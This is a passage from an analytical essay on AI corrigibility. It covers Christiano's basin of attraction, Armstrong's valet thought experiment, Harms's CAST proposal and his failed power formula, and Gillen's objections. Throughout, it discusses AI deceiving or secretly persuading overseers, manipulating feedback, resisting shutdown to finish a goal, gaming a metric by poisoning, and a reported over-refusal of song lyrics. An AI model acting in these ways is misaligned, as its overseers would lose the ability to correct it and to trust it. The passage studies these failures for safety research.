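| GPT-4o | 4.8 |
| Continuing the past trend in a straight line | 7.2 |
| Using the average of past results | 10.6 |

The chapter says the model did 2.2 times better than simple baselines, but that figure holds only against the average of past results, which is a poor guide when opinions have been moving in one direction for decades. The model did 1.5 times better than a straight-line trend. It was also overconfident, and the researcher had to widen its ranges by 21%.

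All the methods missed the largest change. The chapter reports that the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11% in 1973 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 55% in 2024. The fall may be real, or it may come from a change in how the survey was done. The chapter nevertheless forecasts 62% for 2030 and 80% for 2100, with a narrower range of likely values for 2100 than for 2030. That confidence is hard to justify after a miss of about 17 points over such a short period.

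The chapter proposes such forecasts as a target for AI, on the grounds that they approximate what people would value after reflection. But survey results can change without anyone reflecting. The chapter names generational replacement as one cause of the long-term trends, in which older people die and younger people with different views replace them in the survey. A forecast could therefore be exactly right about 2050 and reveal nothing about what an 83-year-old man would decide if he had longer to think.

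## Responses that keep the person able to correct the AI

Once designers have fixed an idealised answer, the real person has little influence. Other proposals let the AI predict without limit but make some decisions depend on what the person actually says and does.

### Only answers that someone actually gives

The simplest such proposal is a rule that a prediction never counts as an answer. Even if the assistant is 99.9% sure that the old man would agree to a night carer, it can't hire one until he has agreed.

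Weddings already work like this. Everyone in the room knows what the couple will say and learns nothing from hearing it, but the couple aren't married until they have said it.

The rule deals with steps 2 and 3 of the argument for every decision it covers. Asking is no longer redundant, because the man's answer has an effect that a forecast of it cannot have. His objection also has its full effect even if the assistant predicted it. But designers have to impose the rule, because an AI that asks only to learn would have no reason to follow it.

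Step 4 still holds, because a yes to a leading question is still an answer he actually gave. The rule may even make this problem worse, since an assistant that could act on its own forecast had no need to persuade him.

Asking questions also takes up the man's time. If the assistant makes forty small decisions a day and each question takes half a minute, he spends twenty minutes a day answering, and he will soon say yes without listening. He could give standing permissions, such as "buy the usual groceries", but the assistant would then have to predict which purchases he meant. It seems better to apply the rule only to decisions that are hard to undo, such as selling the house, so that he takes each question seriously.

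Designers can limit the AI's influence on a person's answer by fixing the question's wording in advance, having someone else ask it, and letting the person take back a yes. These precautions only cover the kinds of influence the designers thought of. An AI that didn't want to influence the person against their wishes would need fewer precautions.

### An AI that wants what its overseer wants now

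Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) defines the term broadly. A corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they didn't, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Christiano thinks this needs no special machinery if the AI acts on what its overseer wants in the short term. Most people want their AI to stop when they press the off button, and they don't want it to lie to them. Such an AI turns itself off because the overseer wants it off, whether or not it learns anything new from the button press.

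Simulating a person well helps an AI keep that person able to correct it. Suppose the AI chooses actions by predicting how happy its overseer would be with each one. If it is considering an action because it would mislead him, it should be able to predict that he would object. Christiano argued that it is easier to tell whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent the plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive people should also be able to predict their objections. He was replying to Yudkowsky's suggestion that judging whether a plan is misleading only seems easy to humans.

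This seems right as long as the AI's question includes the reason for the action. The assistant may well predict that the old man would be fine with it mentioning his daughter's bad nights, but its prediction would probably change if the question included that it was mentioning them to get him to say yes.

Christiano also claims that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An AI that is slightly wrong about its overseer's wishes can still know that he wants it to understand them better. It will therefore help him correct it, and if it designs a successor, it will try to pass on his actual wishes rather than its own mistaken version of them. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine (technically, a basin of attraction), where the slopes lead back to the path, whereas many people picture alignment as a balance beam.

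If an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals, a small difference between their goals could turn it into an opponent. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a corrigible AI's mind would also make it stop being corrigible, and that an AI that learns to be corrigible from examples may fail in situations unlike those examples.

### The valet and the photograph albums

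Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, doubts that anyone can say what a correctable AI should do without working out what people value. He imagines an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look at them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the right pictures on top. A good valet would choose a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on.

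Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him. If the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet has to choose between following the man as he is now, as he used to be, or as he flatteringly remembers himself. If the billionaire wants to give the money to charity and asks what makes a charity good, the valet can shape his values as well as his decision.

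Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn to avoid obvious abuses such as threats and lies. But he argues that if it can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, a list of forbidden methods won't protect people. The AI would have to compare where the person ends up with where they ought to end up, which requires knowing their values, and an AI that knew those could simply act on them. He sees a use for weaker kinds of corrigibility while people develop something better, and compares them to training wheels.

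Christiano replied in the comments that if someone asked whether he wanted his AI to persuade him to adopt some value without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it was trying to change his mind, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions, and it would have to tell more and more lies to stay consistent. Enough questions should therefore separate an AI that respects his control from one that is working hard to undermine it, with little in between.

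Armstrong answered that an AI can mislead people without lying. If asked about his purpose, the valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that in many of the cases the valet's motive determined whether his influence was acceptable. Steering the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs would be fine if the valet did it because the billionaire is frugal, but not if he did it because such charities are easier for the valet to assess.

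Christiano's reply answers part of the objection. An AI doesn't need to know everything a person values to know that the person objects to secret persuasion. The old man would certainly object if his assistant secretly talked him into selling his house. But he has probably never considered whether it should tell him about a neighbour's fall, and his wishes about how it may influence him give it little guidance on that decision.

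### A basin that moves

Wei Dai, another commenter on Armstrong's post, described an AI that openly offers to discuss whether its user should hold some value. It answers every question honestly, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and presents them so clearly that they are very convincing. The user ends up with a mistaken value, and no question would have revealed anything wrong.

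He asked whether the AI should answer to the user as they were before the conversation or as they are now. Christiano said the current user, since otherwise there is no basin of attraction. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin by influencing the user.

Suppose conversations with the assistant shift the old man's wishes by one unit a month, always in the same direction. Each month, his corrections then halve the gap between his wishes and the assistant's idea of them. If the gap starts at one unit or less, it never exceeds two. The assistant looks well corrected every month, but after ten years the man's wishes are 120 units from where they started.

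Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this problem, which he considered less urgent. His goal was an AI that changes people's values only in ways they want, and he didn't expect any AI to remove the risk of moral error. He also thought that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries might have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they never endorsed. Wei Dai wanted an AI at least as good at moral philosophy as at persuasion. That is reasonable, but it requires good judgement from the AI, which a person's power to correct it can't supply.

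### Corrigibility as the only aim

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that AI trained to satisfy people's short-term wishes will be corrigible. In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), he proposes making corrigibility the AI's only top-level goal. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target".

In one of his examples, Max wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that serves Max's wishes might rearrange it anyway if it thought his mistrust was unjustified. A corrigible AI would follow his instructions, even if it was sure the change would make him better off.

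Harms wants the AI to have a single goal because any other goal would give it something to protect. An AI with the goal of curing cancer has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. The only goal of Harms's AI would be to keep a particular person or group, called the principal, able to guide and correct it. It would have no reason to resist if the principal wanted to switch it off, and it would still cure cancer if told to.

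In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) say such an AI should accept shutdown and new goals without resistance, volunteer information about its own flaws, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. They include short stories for teaching the idea to language models, and use the made-up word "anapartistic" because models already associate "corrigible" with other things. In one story, an agent finds a fridge door open. It closes the door, because the principal can reopen it but can't undo the food spoiling, and tells the principal what it has done.

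In another story, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. This agent is labeled as not anapartistic, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An AI that aims only to preserve that power is therefore only as good as the person it answers to. Harms says that superintelligent AI should answer only to wise representatives, and the paper suggests certifying principals and blocking certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such a block is sensible, but it limits the principal's control. The old man's assistant would also need to be sure who its principal was, or his daughter could start giving it orders about his savings.

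The paper presents a research plan and reports no experiments. One proposed test would check whether corrigible behaviour persists as models grow from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Measuring whether orders make a difference

In 2024, Harms also proposed a mathematical measure of a person's power. It scores outcomes by the values the person has. It then compares what happens when the person acts on those values with what would happen if the person acted on other values they might have had:

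power = average of v(outcome when she acts on v) − average of v(outcome when she acts on v′)

Here v is her values and v′ is an alternative set, drawn at random from a fixed range that favours simple ones. The range is fixed so that an AI can't raise the score by making her values more random. In both halves of the formula, the world responds as if her values were v′. An AI that knows her values in some other way therefore gains nothing from that knowledge, and only her actions can make the first half larger than the second.

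In Harms's example, a queen named Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, perhaps by a slip of the tongue. If her order had come from random tastes, she would get each dish equally often, for an average value of 13.3.

| What her servants do | Average value of her meals | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 |
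| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders, read her face and bring her favourite | 80 | 0 |

The third set of servants feeds the queen best, but she has no power, because she would get the same meal whatever she ordered. An assistant that acts on its forecasts of the old man puts him in the same position. He may get everything he would have asked for, but asking makes no difference. The measure rewards an AI for responding to what he does, and a correct forecast that his words cannot change adds nothing to its score. In the queen's case, following this measure makes her meals worse by 10 points.

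Harms's full score multiplies the amount by which the AI increases the person's power by a number that falls towards zero as the AI changes what the person is likely to value. He saw from the start that this second factor was too crude. It would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, in case the discussion changed their mind. It would also discourage the AI from protecting them against other people's manipulation, because the comparison is with the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Timing was also a problem, since an AI that gives equal weight to a person's power at every moment might refuse to shut down today because the person could want its help next year.

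Later, he found a worse flaw. The formula subtracts its second half, so the score rises if the outcome there gets worse. Suppose Alice's order always reveals her tastes completely, and the kitchen also stocks a poison that almost anyone would rate at −100. An AI could adopt a policy of bringing what she ordered if her order doesn't match her real tastes, and bringing the poison if it does.

In the first half of the formula, her order comes from v while her tastes are v′, so they rarely match and the pizza arrives, scoring 80. In the second half, both come from v′, so they match and the poison arrives, scoring −100. Her power is therefore 80 − (−100), or 180, while simple obedience would score 66.7. But in real life her order matches her tastes, so she gets the poison.

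Harms added a note to *0. CAST* saying that his formalism had "failed catastrophically". Removing the second half of the formula would remove the reward for poison. But when the person's orders were ambiguous, an AI might then do what would suit most possible people, such as gathering power and resources until the person clarified them. He now recommends keeping the formula only as a warning. He had advised against training an AI on it before he found the flaw.

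The idea doesn't depend on the formula. A tester could run the old man's assistant twice from the same starting point, with an actor in his place who accepts the carer in one run and refuses her in the other. If she arrives both times, his answer has no effect. This test wouldn't detect an assistant that had steered him towards his answer beforehand, a problem Harms regards as the hard part of corrigibility.

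### Testing on a lake

Harms debated his approach with Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* in November 2025. Both think it would be safest not to build superintelligent AI for now, and both would aim for corrigibility before human values because corrigibility leaves room to fix mistakes. They disagree about whether developers could achieve corrigibility by building an imperfect version and improving it.

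Harms argued that a nearly corrigible AI would help people correct it. It might notice that a certain trick could turn it against its principal, and report the trick as a flaw to fix. With most other goals, getting close doesn't help in this way. For example, an AI that nearly wants to shut itself down may do so harmlessly, but it won't help anyone find out what went wrong.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders can fix the leaks and drag that testing reveals, but the ship also has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. A ship that passes every test on the lake may still break up in that storm, so the builders have to understand how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with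 many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen expects developers to fix everything their tests can detect and then have no further test failures to learn from.

Some of the hidden faults he suggests involve predicting an overseer. An AI might predict what its overseer would say only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does, and so stop doing this as it learns. Another AI might predict a mentor so accurately that it knows what the mentor would overlook. It could then avoid everything the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would reject if he thought about them. Either fault might not show up early. Developers who see bad behaviour can train the AI on examples of it, but this may stop the behaviour without fixing the fault that caused it.

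Harms accepts much of this. In the debate, he said that such training can hide a fault, and that persuading AI companies to adopt his aim would not by itself lower his estimate of the danger. A few days later, he wrote that the basin metaphor makes gradual improvement look easier than it is, because a small change to a mind can greatly change how corrigible it is. He still considers corrigibility the best available target.

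A commenter asked Gillen why an AI couldn't report its faults as they began to appear, and pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected many of the changes to be too quick or too messy to catch.

His objection matters more the further an AI moves from the conditions it was tested in. The old man's assistant will book carers next year much as it does today, and its developer can withdraw it if it starts to ignore him. An AI that designs its own successors faces many more situations that its tests didn't cover.

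### Obeying an instruction before it comes

Another proposal is to change the kind of feedback people can give. When an AI learns from rewards alone, no pattern of rewards can rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns a reward is good. An AI that accepted this hypothesis would have reason to manipulate the person who gives the rewards.

The proposal builds on logical induction, in which a market sets an AI's beliefs. Simple programs called traders bet on statements, and the prices serve as the AI's probabilities. Traders that bet well get richer and gain more influence over the prices. Under the proposal, the human trainer can add any trader to the market, including one that cancels out an existing trader by making the opposite bets. The trainer can therefore make any change to what the AI believes or does, and can tell it directly that approval gained by manipulation doesn't count.

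An AI trained in this way acts on feedback it foresees. If it predicts that the trainer will soon say that staying still is best, it stays still immediately. But if the assistant predicts on Thursday that the old man will say on Friday, "Having no carer is best," it cancels Thursday's carer too, although he wanted her. He can control when the assistant obeys by planning to give a more limited instruction on Friday, such as "No carers from tonight until I tell you otherwise." The assistant then foresees that instruction instead, which doesn't apply to Thursday.

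If the AI treated all predicted feedback alike, it could manipulate the man into planning a convenient instruction and then obey it. The proposal therefore has the AI accept all the feedback it has already received but distrust future feedback that it would get by manipulation. The trainer has to teach the AI to tell manipulated feedback from legitimate feedback, and spot any traders that gain influence by manipulating the trainer. An AI with a wrong idea of manipulation could also alter itself to ignore genuine corrections. Nobody has yet shown how to remove both that incentive and the incentive to manipulate people at the same time.

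Acting early on a predicted "stop" is usually safer than acting early on a predicted "go ahead". If the assistant wrongly predicts that the man will refuse to sell his house, he can tell it to go ahead later, but if it wrongly predicts that he will agree, it may sell the house before he can object. Designers could combine this proposal with the rule about actual answers, so that a prediction can stop the assistant from acting but only the man's own words can permit an irreversible action. Inaction can also do harm, such as when the assistant holds off on calling an ambulance.

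### Keeping people hard to predict

All these proposals allow the AI to have an accurate simulator, but designers could also try to prevent it from having one. In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a case for developing advanced AI without detailed models of people. Their example was an AI that designs a city's transport system. If reviewers like the design and the AI knows nothing about them, the design is probably good. But if the AI can model the reviewers, it may have found a design that wins their approval without being good, so their approval is weaker evidence of the design's quality.

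Keeping knowledge of people out of an AI would undercut the first four steps of the argument, since an AI that can't predict a person's answers has to ask for them and can't easily steer them. But the AI would be bad at anything that depends on understanding people. It might design a bridge well, but an assistant that didn't know that old men can be proud would be a poor judge of when to bring up a night carer. Such knowledge is also hard to keep out of a language model, which learns from text that people wrote, largely about themselves.

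A milder version would let the assistant know about people in general but not give it the man's interviews and emails. At present, this might not make its predictions much worse, since personal answers hardly improved the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' digital twins. The loss would grow as simulators got better at using personal data. Withholding the data also wouldn't stop an assistant that talks to him every day from gathering its own.

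The opposite approach is to improve people's abilities, through education or tools that help them reason, so that they keep thinking of things the AI hasn't foreseen. Being unpredictable helps only if it comes from knowing or noticing something the AI doesn't, as when the old man knows that the neighbour's grandson will be sleeping in the spare room. If he tossed a coin before each answer instead, nobody could predict him better than half the time, but the assistant would learn nothing from his answers about what he wants.

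More capable people would also be better at spotting leading questions, which is useful even if the AI can predict their answers. But education takes years, and AI systems currently improve much faster than people do. If the tools are AI systems, they are another source of influence, and a person who relies on one for every decision may become easier to predict. This approach may help for a while, but it seems unlikely to keep people hard to predict as simulators improve.

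### What developers ask of their models

Some developers already ask their models to accept correction even when the model is confident it is right. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree, and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining to get its way. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident, and even correct, that resisting would be good, but people don't have Claude's evidence and need to be able to trust it anyway.

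This is close to the kind of rule needed to address the problem of fully updated deference, because it still applies when the AI has nothing left to learn. It differs from CAST because Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own, and Harms thinks corrigibility becomes fragile when mixed with other goals. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or evading shutdown.

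Written rules don't show how a model will behave. In the debate with Gillen, Harms said that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was not corrigible in his sense, citing its refusal of a request for song lyrics. He added that developers can correct such models because the models are too weak to stop them, which is no evidence that a stronger model would allow correction.

The rules also don't specify who may correct the AI. In the debate, Harms discussed a user who asks Claude for help setting up a biology laboratory to prevent a pandemic. He would have Claude check with Anthropic's staff, because he thinks Claude should be corrigible to Anthropic and not to the user. An assistant following that rule could accept every change its developer made and still keep sending the old man a carer he had told to go home. The old man can send her away only if the developer gives his instructions authority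 too.
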